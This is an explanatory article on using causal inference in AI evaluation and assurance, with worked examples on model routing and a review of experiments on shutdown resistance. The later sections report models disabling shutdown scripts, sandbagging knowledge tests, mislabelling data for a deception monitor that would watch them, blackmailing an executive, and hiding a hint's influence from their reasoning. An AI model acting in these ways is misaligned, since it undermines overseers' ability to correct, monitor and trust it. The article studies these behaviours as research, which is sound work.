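# Causal inference in the assurance of AI systems: what it adds to correlational evaluation

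## What does a causal claim say that a correlation does not?

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, and traces the term to accountancy. Developers and deployers can do this work themselves or pay an outside firm to do it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) aims to encourage the use of outside firms. The evidence usually goes to someone else, such as a regulator or a buyer, who has to decide how far to rely on the system.

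Causal inference is the study of what would happen if something were changed, and of the assumptions needed to learn this from data. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists developed most of it to answer questions about people, such as whether a drug lowers mortality. It is relevant to AI assurance because regulators and buyers have many causal questions but receive mostly non-causal evidence.

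Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters. Its assurance team might claim a frequency (the model omits a medication in 2% of letters), an explanation (it omits medications because they come late in a long record) and the effect of a change (a second model that checks each letter would halve the omissions). Scoring the model on a thousand past letters supports the claim about frequency. It doesn't establish the explanation or the effect of adding a second model, even if the scores show more omissions when the record is long. Patients with long records also take more medications, so there are more to omit, and shortening the records might not reduce omissions.

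A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It usually produces one number, the share of tasks the system got right. In *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out that this number can stand for accuracy on the fixed items or for accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The choice affects the error bars, but both quantities are frequencies. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations of this type "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

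The score for one part of a system may not show how much that part affects the system's output. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) tested this on agents that answer questions about videos. One stage of such an agent, grounding, locates the relevant stretch of the video. The study intervened on grounding by supplying the correct stretch in one condition and a random stretch of the same length in another, then measured how much the accuracy of the answers changed over 2,522 items. Across nine configurations of the agents, none of five existing benchmark scores detectably predicted the size of the change. Good grounding was associated with correct answers, but it did not predict whether grounding determined them. With only nine configurations, the study could have missed a moderate relation. Even so, the scores would have given an engineer little help in deciding which stage to repair.

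*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in the evaluation of agents that use software tools to work through long tasks. A benchmark run can show that the agent failed, but not whether a human check on one of its actions partway through would have prevented the failure.

The distinction between causal and correlational claims is older than language models. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which means predicting how things would be if the world had been different. An algorithm may use a previous hospital stay to predict very well which heart-failure patients will die within five years, but this does not show that admitting fewer patients would save lives. The paper also separates the size of an effect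 from its explanation, since a randomised trial can measure what a treatment does even when nobody knows how it works.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions in a hierarchy of three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one (Pearl, 2018, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*). *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the hierarchy to a language model's refusal of harmful requests, which gives a question about AI at each level.

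Association concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where we observe x. For example, if certain activations (the numbers a model computes between prompt and answer) are associated with refusal, an observer can predict refusals from them. But the activations may not cause the refusals, because something earlier in the network could cause both.

Intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets X to x from outside. For example, engineers can overwrite the activations with a chosen value, run the rest of the computation, and check whether the model refuses more often. If it does, that supports the claim that changing these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions. Refusal may also have other causes, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

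A counterfactual question is about a case that has already happened. Pearl writes it as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. For example, after a model has complied with a harmful prompt, we can ask whether it would have refused that prompt had its activations been different. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional from counterfactual questions by time, since the former are usually about the future and the latter about the past.

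A claim about how often something happens is associational, and a claim about what a change would do is interventional. Explanations can be interventional or counterfactual. The question "Why does the model refuse prompts like these?" is mostly about interventions, while "Why did it comply this time?" is counterfactual.

Pearl illustrates the gap between association and intervention with a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. Past sales at the high price are a poor guide because customers may have been responding to the same circumstances that led the shop to charge it. Pearl holds that passive observation cannot close this gap, "regardless of how big the data".

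### Potential outcomes, graphs and models

Statisticians have a second notation for the same ideas. A potential outcome, written Y(a), is the outcome a case would have if its treatment were a. The treatment can be anything one could set, including which of two models handles a query. For a single query, Y(large) is whether the large model would solve it, and Y(small) is whether the small model would. The causal effect for that query is the difference between Y(large) and Y(small).

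A log never contains both potential outcomes for a case, only the one under the treatment the case received. Analysts therefore usually aim for an average effect over many cases, but an average can hide large individual effects. Miguel Hernán and James Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates this with an invented table of both potential outcomes for twenty members of Zeus's family, with a heart transplant as the treatment. Ten would die if all twenty had the transplant and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six of them and save six others. An observer who sees only what happened would find that 7 of the 13 people with a transplant died, compared with 3 of the 7 without one, so the transplant would appear harmful.

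Both discrepancies matter in assurance. An association can appear where there is no average effect, as with the 7 in 13 and the 3 in 7. A model update that breaks as many cases as it fixes leaves the average score unchanged, but it still matters to the users whose cases broke.

A causal graph shows which variables directly affect which. If two models share a stream of queries, the graph might have arrows from a query's difficulty to the choice of model, and from both of these to success. The graph's assumptions are in the arrows it leaves out. For example, leaving out an arrow from time of day to success means assuming that time of day has no direct effect on success.

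A structural causal model gives each variable in the graph a function that determines its value, and adds background variables for everything the graph leaves out. In the same example, the choice of model is a function of difficulty and randomness in the software that makes the choice. Success is a function of difficulty, the chosen model and randomness in how that model generates text. The intervention do(model = large) replaces the function that chose the model with the constant "large" and leaves the other functions unchanged. To answer a counterfactual question, one also holds the background variables at the values they had in the actual case.

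In a causal graph, a confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. For example, a query's difficulty may affect both which model gets it and whether the answer is right. A mediator lies on the path from the treatment to the outcome. In a system that looks up documents before it answers, the documents mediate the effect of the search settings on the answer. A collider is a common effect of two variables. If a team reviews every answer that is very long or has a complaint, whether an answer is reviewed is a collider. Short answers are reviewed only if they have complaints, so length and complaints look negatively related among the reviewed answers even if they are unrelated overall.

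Whether an analyst should adjust for a variable depends on its causal role. Comparing cases with the same value of a confounder removes a bias. Adjusting for a mediator in this way removes part of the effect under study, and adjusting for a collider can create an association between unrelated variables. Hernán and colleagues give the example of maternal smoking, birth weight and infant death. Birth weight is correlated with both smoking and infant death, so an automatic procedure would select it for adjustment. But smoking lowers birth weight, and among babies of low birth weight, those of smokers have lower mortality than those of non-smokers. An analyst who adjusts for birth weight may therefore wrongly conclude that smoking protects small babies. Comparing two chatbots on answers of the same length carries the same risk, because the choice of chatbot affects the length.

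### The router example

Companies that run several language models often use a router, a program that balances quality against cost by choosing one model for each query. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) notes that the router's log records the outcome only for the model that handled the query, and that the router's past choices bias comparisons between models. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical pattern, in which the larger model gets the harder queries and therefore looks worse than it is.

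An invented log of 2,000 queries shows how large the error can be. The router sent 1,000 to each model, with most of the hard queries going to the large model and most of the easy ones to the small model.

| | Easy queries solved | Hard queries solved | All queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 190 of 200 (95%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) |
| Small model | 720 of 800 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

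The small model leads by 13 points overall, but the large model does better on both easy and hard queries. The order reverses in the totals because 80% of the queries the large model received were hard, while only 20% of the small model's were. The large model's total is therefore 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%, and the small model's is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

Of the 2,000 queries, half are easy and half are hard. To estimate how each model would do if it handled all of them, one gives both models that same mix:

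Large model: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

Small model: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

The large model now leads by 12.5 points. The current system solves 1,470 of 2,000 queries, or 73.5%. A manager who trusts the raw totals and moves all traffic to the small model expects to solve 80% of queries but solves 65%. Moving all traffic to the large model would have raised the rate to 77.5%.

The general rule comes from writing the same steps in symbols. Let A be the model, D the difficulty, and Y = 1 a solved query. The raw success rate of model a is

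P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ_d P(Y = 1 | A = a, D = d) × P(D = d | A = a)

where Σ_d means adding up over the levels of difficulty. The quantity of interest is the success rate if model a handled every query, P(Y(a) = 1). By the ordinary rules of probability, this is

P(Y(a) = 1) = Σ_d P(Y(a) = 1 | D = d) × P(D = d)

The term P(Y(a) = 1 | D = d) covers queries that model a never saw. Suppose, though, that among queries of equal difficulty those that went to model a were no different from the rest. Then the term equals P(Y(a) = 1 | A = a, D = d), which covers only the queries model a did handle. For those queries the potential outcome is the outcome in the log, so one can write Y in place of Y(a). The result is the adjustment formula:

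P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ_d P(Y = 1 | A = a, D = d) × P(D = d)

The adjustment formula differs from the raw rate only in the last factor, which weights each level of difficulty by its share of all queries rather than its share of the queries model a received. Pearl derives the formula from a graph in which a third variable affects both treatment and outcome. Hernán and Robins derive it from potential outcomes and call it standardisation.

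The size of the large model's lead depends on the population of queries as well as on the two models. If only a fifth of future queries were hard, the large model would solve 88% and the small one 80%, a gap of 8 points. In this example the large model does better under any mix of easy and hard queries, by between 5 and 20 points.

Such reversals are called Simpson's paradox. Hernán and colleagues say they seem paradoxical because people fail to see that the right analysis depends on the causal structure. The same numbers in the table above would need a different analysis if the columns were short and long conversations and a coin toss had decided which model each user got. The large model would then be causing long conversations, so length would be a mediator. Adjusting for length would hide part of the large model's effect, so the correct comparison would be the raw one, which puts the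 small model ahead by 13 points. Because the same numbers can support opposite conclusions, only knowledge of how the data came about can decide between them.

### The conditions behind the formula

In the derivation, the phrase "no different from the rest" stands for the condition of no unmeasured confounding. Among queries of the same recorded difficulty, the router's choice must be independent of how well either model would have handled the query. The condition fails if the label "hard" covers both hard and very hard queries and the router sends the very hard ones to the large model. The large model's 60% then understates its performance, and the gap of 12.5 points is too small. For real routers, Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the prompt and the rest of the logged context are enough to meet the condition.

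Positivity requires that every kind of query had some chance of going to each model. If the router had sent all hard queries to the large model, the small model's entry for hard queries would be empty. The log would contain no data to support a figure filled in by guessing or by using a statistical model to extrapolate from easier queries.

The treatment must also be well defined. Hernán and Robins observe that "the effect of a heart transplant" is ambiguous if Zeus would survive with one surgeon and die with another. "The large model" is also ambiguous if the provider replaced it halfway through the month, or if some of its queries ran with different instructions. The 60% is then an average over several systems and may not match any system that someone could deploy.

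Finally, the treatment of one case must not affect the outcome of another. Statisticians call a violation of this condition interference. In Hernán and Robins's example, Zeus dies after his transplant because he is upset that Hera received one. With a router, the likely cause of interference is load. If sending all 2,000 queries to the large model slowed it until some requests timed out, its success rate would fall below 77.5%, even though every figure in the log was correct.

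Tsiourvas and colleagues state versions of these conditions for routing logs, and Sawarni and colleagues for agents. Analysts can probe some of the conditions indirectly but cannot confirm them from the log alone. In Pearl's three-variable graph, where the third variable affects both treatment and outcome and the treatment affects the outcome, the assumptions have no testable implications because they are compatible with any data set. A developer can score a predictive model by comparing its predictions with fresh outcomes from the same source, but Hernán and colleagues argue that no comparable score exists for a causal estimate from observational data, even when the measurements are perfect.

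### Identification and estimation

Calculating an effect from data can go wrong at two separate steps, identification and estimation. Identification means showing that the data and the stated assumptions together determine the value of the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. Estimation means approximating that value from a finite sample. In the router example, the estimand is the difference between P(Y(large) = 1) and P(Y(small) = 1). The adjustment formula identifies it, given the four conditions, and 12.5 points is an estimate of it.

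More data reduces only sampling error. With 1,000 queries per model, the raw gap is 13 points in favour of the small model, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points either way. With a thousand times as many queries in the same proportions, the margin shrinks to about 0.12 points, but the gap stays the same. If the four conditions hold, the effect is 12.5 points in favour of the large model, so the raw comparison is off by 25.5 points at either sample size.

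The adjusted gap also has a margin of error, about 4.2 points, which is slightly wider than the raw gap's. Most of it comes from the 200 hard queries that went to the small model. More data would narrow this margin, especially more hard queries sent to the small model. Estimation is harder with real logs, because the confounder may be an entire prompt or conversation instead of a label with two values. In that case, analysts use weighting and other estimators.

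Biased measurement, like confounding, can prevent identification of a causal effect. Frauen and colleagues consider an evaluation that uses a language model to judge answers. If the model is biased towards long answers and there are no unbiased human ratings to compare it with, its scores do not identify the effect of a design change on how useful the answers are to people. Collecting more scores makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

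### Randomised experiments and rerunning

Randomisation ensures the condition that is hardest to defend. If a coin toss decides which model gets each query, the choice no longer depends on the query's difficulty or any of its other properties, including those that nobody recorded. In the graph, every arrow into the choice of model disappears. Each model then receives about the same mix of easy and hard queries, so the unadjusted success rates come out near 77.5% and 65%.

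If the assistants in a large randomised trial misread their instructions and treat the group that should have had the placebo, the results should be the same, because chance alone decided who was in which group. Hernán and Robins, who give this example, call groups with this property exchangeable.

The coin does not have to be fair, or the same for every case. A router could toss one coin for easy queries, with a 20% chance of the large model, and another for hard queries, with an 80% chance. On average this would produce the invented log above. The raw totals would still mislead, but the adjustment formula would now rest on a known procedure rather than an assumption about the router. Randomisation does not fix vague treatments or interference, however. An experiment still has the first problem if the model changes halfway through, and the second if the model slows down under load.

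Experiments in medicine and social policy are often slow, expensive or unethical, but they are much easier to run on AI systems. An evaluator with access to a model can copy it, return it to the same starting state and run it again with one thing changed. Pearl illustrates the limits of experiments with patients who have taken a drug. No one can run the experiment on them again to see how they would have fared without it. An evaluator can do almost exactly that with language models, by sending the same query to the large model and the small one and observing both potential outcomes. Confounding is impossible because the two sets of queries are identical, and positivity holds because every query receives both treatments.

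Go is an extreme case. Hernán and colleagues note that the difference between prediction and causal inference stops mattering for the decisions of a program learning Go, because the program has complete information about the rules and the position and can play any number of games, each of which is an experiment. Most deployed AI systems fall somewhere between Go and medicine.

One reason is the cost of running every query through every candidate model. Tsiourvas and colleagues consider this impractical, and new models soon make the results out of date. Another reason is that language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A potential outcome is then better thought of as a probability. Hernán and Robins give the example of a patient, Zeus, who has a 90% chance of dying if treated and a 10% chance if not. Repeated runs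 estimate such probabilities well, but they cannot show what a different model would have done on one past occasion, because that also depends on the random choices it would have made.

When an agent acts over many steps, replaying its run also requires restoring its surroundings. Some researchers replay a run from a saved point with one action altered. Sawarni and colleagues instead let each run go forward once and randomly decide whether a reviewer steps in at each point where one could. This design guarantees that interventions are random, and it requires neither replay nor access to the agent's internal state.

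Another limit is that evaluators can copy and reset the software but not the people it affects. A hospital can run two models on the same patient record as often as it likes and compare the letters they draft, but it can send the patient home with only one letter, so it cannot observe whether the other would have prevented a readmission. For outcomes that depend on people, an evaluator of AI, like an epidemiologist, observes only one potential outcome per case and must either randomise or defend the conditions above.

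## How can experiments on prompts and training show why a model behaves as it does?

Anyone who can rerun a language model with a different prompt can measure how the change affects its behaviour. Explaining the behaviour is harder, because several explanations usually fit the same result. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that interferes with shutdown procedures much less often than other models do. The model may be less inclined to protect itself, or less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. Both explanations fit the low rate, but they predict different behaviour when the threat to the model does not look like a shutdown.

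To choose between such explanations, an evaluator needs to make a change for which they predict different results. Here the evaluator could vary whether interfering would keep the model running. A model that interferes to protect itself should do so less when interference is useless, while a model with a general habit of interfering should interfere just as often. The evaluator keeps the rest of the prompt fixed or, when varying several things at once, randomizes each one independently.

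Each version needs many runs, because models choose their words partly at random, and several paraphrases, because incidental wording can matter. With Y = 1 for a run in which the model interferes, the effect is

P(Y = 1 | do(interference works)) − P(Y = 1 | do(interference is useless))

averaged over the paraphrases and reported with a margin of error. Ten thousand runs of one wording give a precise estimate for that wording, but the margin of error then leaves out the variation between wordings.

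### The dispute over shutdown resistance

A model resists shutdown when it acts to stop people or software from turning it off. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested thirteen models for this behaviour in more than 100,000 trials at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported the results in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Each model worked through simple maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, a notice warned that running the command again would shut the machine down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown, for example by disabling the shutdown script, and went on to answer later problems.

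The philosopher David Thorstad reviews the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the message said that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

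Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was placed in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Some models interfered in up to 97% of runs (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%) despite an explicit instruction not to.

These comparisons identify the effects of wording and position on resistance in one environment. They do not establish whether the models were protecting themselves, trying to finish the maths problems, or unsure which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

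In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar environment to investigate the reasons. They mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade did, counting a run as non-compliant unless the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Gemini complied in 7% of runs with the original prompt, and in 84% when the prompt included a warning that a shutdown might come and an instruction to allow it. They then tried three further versions in which a model protecting itself would be expected to behave differently from one trying to complete its task.

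| Version | Prediction if the model is protecting itself | Prediction if it is trying to finish the task | Gemini's compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives shutdown priority over the task | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | 100% |
| The prompt also says the model will be wiped and replaced | Resistance grows | No change | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes after the task is finished | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | 100% |

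OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive, though they acknowledged that the models might have a mild preference for survival.

Palisade's researchers largely agreed. One replied online that they too attributed the resistance mostly to a drive to complete the task and had never claimed otherwise. The researcher added that giving shutdown priority had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested, and that with enough searching one can find a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves, so at least part of the disagreement came from how the prompts were worded.

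A different objection came up in the forum discussion of the DeepMind test. A model might recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with its goal, but still give more weight to an explicit instruction. Its compliance would then not show that it had no tendency to avoid shutdown, because the instruction could have overridden that tendency.

A calculation with odds supports this objection. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose a threat of deletion triples the odds that a model resists. If the model would otherwise resist in half of all runs, the threat raises the rate to 75%. If a clear instruction has already cut the rate to 1 in 100,000, the threat raises it to 3 in 100,000, and researchers will almost certainly see no resistance in 1,000 runs, with or without the threat. To measure the threat's effect, they need to compare runs with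 and without it in a setting where the model sometimes resists and sometimes complies.

The first two versions in the table therefore show that the wording had a large effect, but they are a weak test for a survival tendency. The third is a better test because it used the original instructions, without the statement of priority, and removed the conflict with the task. No model resisted. But zero cases in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and the models still had a plain request to obey.

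Palisade did vary the threat where resistance was common. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling a model it would never run again modestly raised sabotage in models that already showed it. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that models in this environment resisted mainly to complete their task, though the threat itself may have had a smaller effect. They don't show how models would behave elsewhere. Thorstad objects that Palisade studied a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that this is a poor basis for predicting behaviour in a catastrophe.

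Zhang and colleagues tested for self-protection more directly, with newer models and a wider range of tasks. They built matched pairs of scenarios in which an agent faces the same decision and the only difference is who would bear the consequences. In one pair, the agent labels transcripts to train a tool for detecting deception. It mislabelled 21% of deceptive transcripts when the tool would monitor the agent itself, and 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. In another pair, agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

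The transcript result is stronger evidence of self-protection than the knowledge test result, because someone gets monitored in every version. In the knowledge test, agents might have reacted the same way to any bad consequence.

Other paired comparisons suggest that models sometimes resist because of the task or other people. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also opposed a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove them (51%). So models probably resist shutdown for more than one reason, and the effect of a given change can differ between models. Threatening restriction instead of permanent deletion reduced successful resistance by 39 points in Claude Haiku 5.5 and hardly changed it in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

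### Separating the parts of a prompt edit

The section above treats each edit to a prompt as one treatment, but many edits change several things. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told Gemini to give shutdown priority, they also told it to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. They added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the earlier non-compliance may therefore have been a misunderstanding about procedure, and the rise in compliance from 84% to 100% is the joint effect of both instructions.

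The notice that the model would be wiped and replaced can also be read in two ways. The experimenters meant it as a threat, but Thorstad treats it as a reason for the shutdown, which could make a model more willing to comply. If it had both effects, they might have cancelled out.

Palisade's strongest wording combined capital letters, a clause about unfinished tasks and a statement of priority. Even moving an unchanged sentence from the user's message to the system prompt changes both where the sentence appears and who seems to have written it.

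A factorial design separates such components by testing them in every combination. For clarity, emphasis and position, each with two settings, there are eight prompts. The average effect of emphasis is the difference it makes at each combination of clarity and position, averaged over the four combinations:

Effect of emphasis = ¼ Σ_{c,s} [P(Y = 1 | do(emphatic, c, s)) − P(Y = 1 | do(plain, c, s))]

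where c stands for clarity and s for position. The four differences can also reveal an interaction, for example if capital letters help only when the instruction is unclear.

The design also needs fewer runs. With 500 runs of each prompt, or 4,000 in all, every component has 2,000 runs at each setting. Changing one component at a time from a common baseline would take 8,000 runs to get 2,000 on each side of every comparison, and could not detect interactions. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) applies a full factorial design to manipulative prompts. It crosses one feature of the system prompt with four styles of pressure from the user, such as personal insults and conditional approval, to make 32 prompts for the same set of questions.

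The number of combinations doubles with each new two-setting component, so large studies sample from them. Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, varied twelve features of a scenario independently and at random, across 11 environments and 23 models. They collected 628,653 samples of models that had an opportunity to act against people's wishes, for instance by hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They then fitted the model

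log odds of unsanctioned action = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

where F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, each c is the estimated effect of one feature, and b is a baseline for each combination of model and environment. Effects on this scale are odds ratios. A ratio of 2 to 1 takes a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%, so the scale allows comparisons between rare and common behaviours. The formula has no interaction terms. It assumes that a threat, for example, multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever goal the prompt states.

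Giving the model a goal and setting up a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it had some of the largest effects. Of the clear effects these two features had on a particular model in a particular environment, 92% were increases in unsanctioned action. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects. Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that models were not calculating consequences, although the scenarios conveyed this feature more subtly than the others.

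The study's first scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers adjusted them until it appeared. This can bias the results even with random assignment. Suppose a researcher adjusts a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then deletes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Some decrease is likely even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher chose the wording for its high rate of misbehaviour with the threat present. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. To limit it, they tested each adjustment on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. They still optimised the scenarios to produce bad behaviour, so the effects may differ in ordinary use.

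### Stated reasons as evidence

Models often explain their actions, when someone asks or in a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. *ShutdownMod* (2026) collects the reasons that agents gave for not stopping when asked. Agents that carried on usually questioned whether the request was genuine if it concerned an emergency in a live system, and usually put the task first if the shutdown was scheduled.

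A model's explanation of its own action is associational evidence about the action's cause. The prompt and the model's internal computation produce both the explanation and the action, so the two can occur together even if the stated reason had no influence. One way to test a stated reason is to change the circumstance it refers to. When Palisade put the instruction to allow shutdown in the user's message, the models' explanations for ignoring it often cited the higher rank of the developer's instructions. If that had been the cause, moving the instruction to the developer's prompt should have increased compliance, but the models resisted shutdown more often.

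Altering the input can also reveal causes that a model never mentions. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave an open reasoning model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They ran each version 100 times and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a run in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed the hint's effect. Because the researchers chose these runs by hand, the experiment doesn't show how common such omissions are.

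They then deleted the hint and gave the model the same question followed by the opening sentences of its earlier reasoning. The more of that reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The text had carried the hint's influence without naming it, usually through small biases that built up gradually. This fits the view in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't name the hint, since the written steps did affect the answer. But the reasoning still wouldn't fully explain to an auditor why the model took those steps.

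Macar and colleagues also examined a scenario in which models blackmail an executive who plans to replace them. Some of the models' reasoning included sentences saying that their own survival was important. The researchers removed these sentences and had the models continue from that point, repeating this until the idea no longer came back. This had a negligible effect on the final decision, while sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. This is good evidence that the statements about survival did not drive the decision. The threat of replacement may still have had an effect, because it could influence the plan without the model writing anything about survival. Only an experiment that removes the threat from the prompt can measure its total effect.

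Agents' stated reasons can still be informative. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with restriction, the share of runs in which agents resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. This is what one would expect if the stated reasons were at least partly accurate.

An evaluator can search on a large scale for causes of a model's decisions that the model does not mention. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this search for seven models making hiring, loan and admissions decisions. They found that features such as writing formality affected the decisions, though the models did not cite them as reasons. Training can increase the influence of a cause that a model rarely mentions. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic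 from problems that came with usually reliable hints. As training went on, it followed wrong hints much more often but still seldom mentioned them.

### Training as the treatment

Experiments on prompts change only the input to a trained model. To find out why the model has a tendency at all, researchers can train models with and without a suspected cause, such as a source of data or a reward for certain behaviour, and compare the results.

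In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way people write about AI affects the behaviour of models trained on that text. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the baseline on ordinary web text and a second model on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in several thousand short scenarios. Some scenarios came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. Others came from textbooks and had no matching synthetic documents.

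| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The comparison between the last two rows best isolates the effect of the documents' content, since both models received the same amount of synthetic text. Filtering changed two things at once, because the researchers replaced the deleted documents with repeats of others, so the filtered model saw less about AI and more repetition. The benefit of the documents about aligned AI lasted through later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on those documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared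 with 34% for the baseline.

The error bars in this study cover eight ways of formatting the questions. They do not cover the chance variation between training runs, which comes from the random seed, a number that determines things like the starting weights and the order of the data. If the question is what a kind of data does to models in general, the unit of replication is the training run. With R runs for each kind of data and n test answers from each run, the variance of the difference between two kinds is roughly

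2 × (σ²_run / R + σ²_answer / (R × n))

where σ_run measures the variation between runs and σ_answer the variation between answers from the same model. More test questions shrink only the second term.

If runs on the same data typically differed from their average by 5 percentage points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, even with unlimited test questions. The increase from 45% to 51% could then easily be chance, and it did not appear in the textbook scenarios. The fall from 45% to 9% would be very hard to explain by chance.

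Repeating the training with different random seeds would help, but each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so five runs of each of the four models would take 400,000 hours. Frauen and colleagues note that retraining for every candidate mixture of data is often impractical, so developers rely on heuristics or small experiments instead. Averages over a few seeds can also mislead. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), runs that differed only in their seed ended with qualitatively different levels of misalignment, so their average may not describe any of them.

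Controlled comparisons take much less compute when researchers use fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Researchers have used it to study emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. One explanation is that the model treats the code as evidence that it is a malicious assistant in general. If so, a system prompt that accounts for the insecure code during training should reduce the change in the model's general character. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code with and without such a prompt, then testing it without the prompt.

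As predicted, telling the model during training that it was malicious, or that its code often contained subtle errors, greatly reduced the later misalignment. A placebo prompt of similar form, which described the model as writing code but did not mention errors, had no such benefit. This rules out the possibility that any extra instruction would have worked.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar test with adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. During training, the researchers attached an adapter that carried an unwanted trait, so that the model would not learn the trait itself. They removed the adapter afterwards. A random adapter of the same size made no difference, and one that carried an unrelated trait helped somewhat, but less than the one that carried the unwanted trait. The model may have learned to show the unwanted trait only when the matching adapter was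 present, so part of the apparent benefit could come from removing a cue.

Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts could still bring out broad misalignment in their treated models, including one that said only that the model wrote insecure code. Their experiment identifies the effect of the training prompt on behaviour under ordinary test conditions. As with shutdown resistance, low rates under one set of prompts do not show that the tendency is absent.

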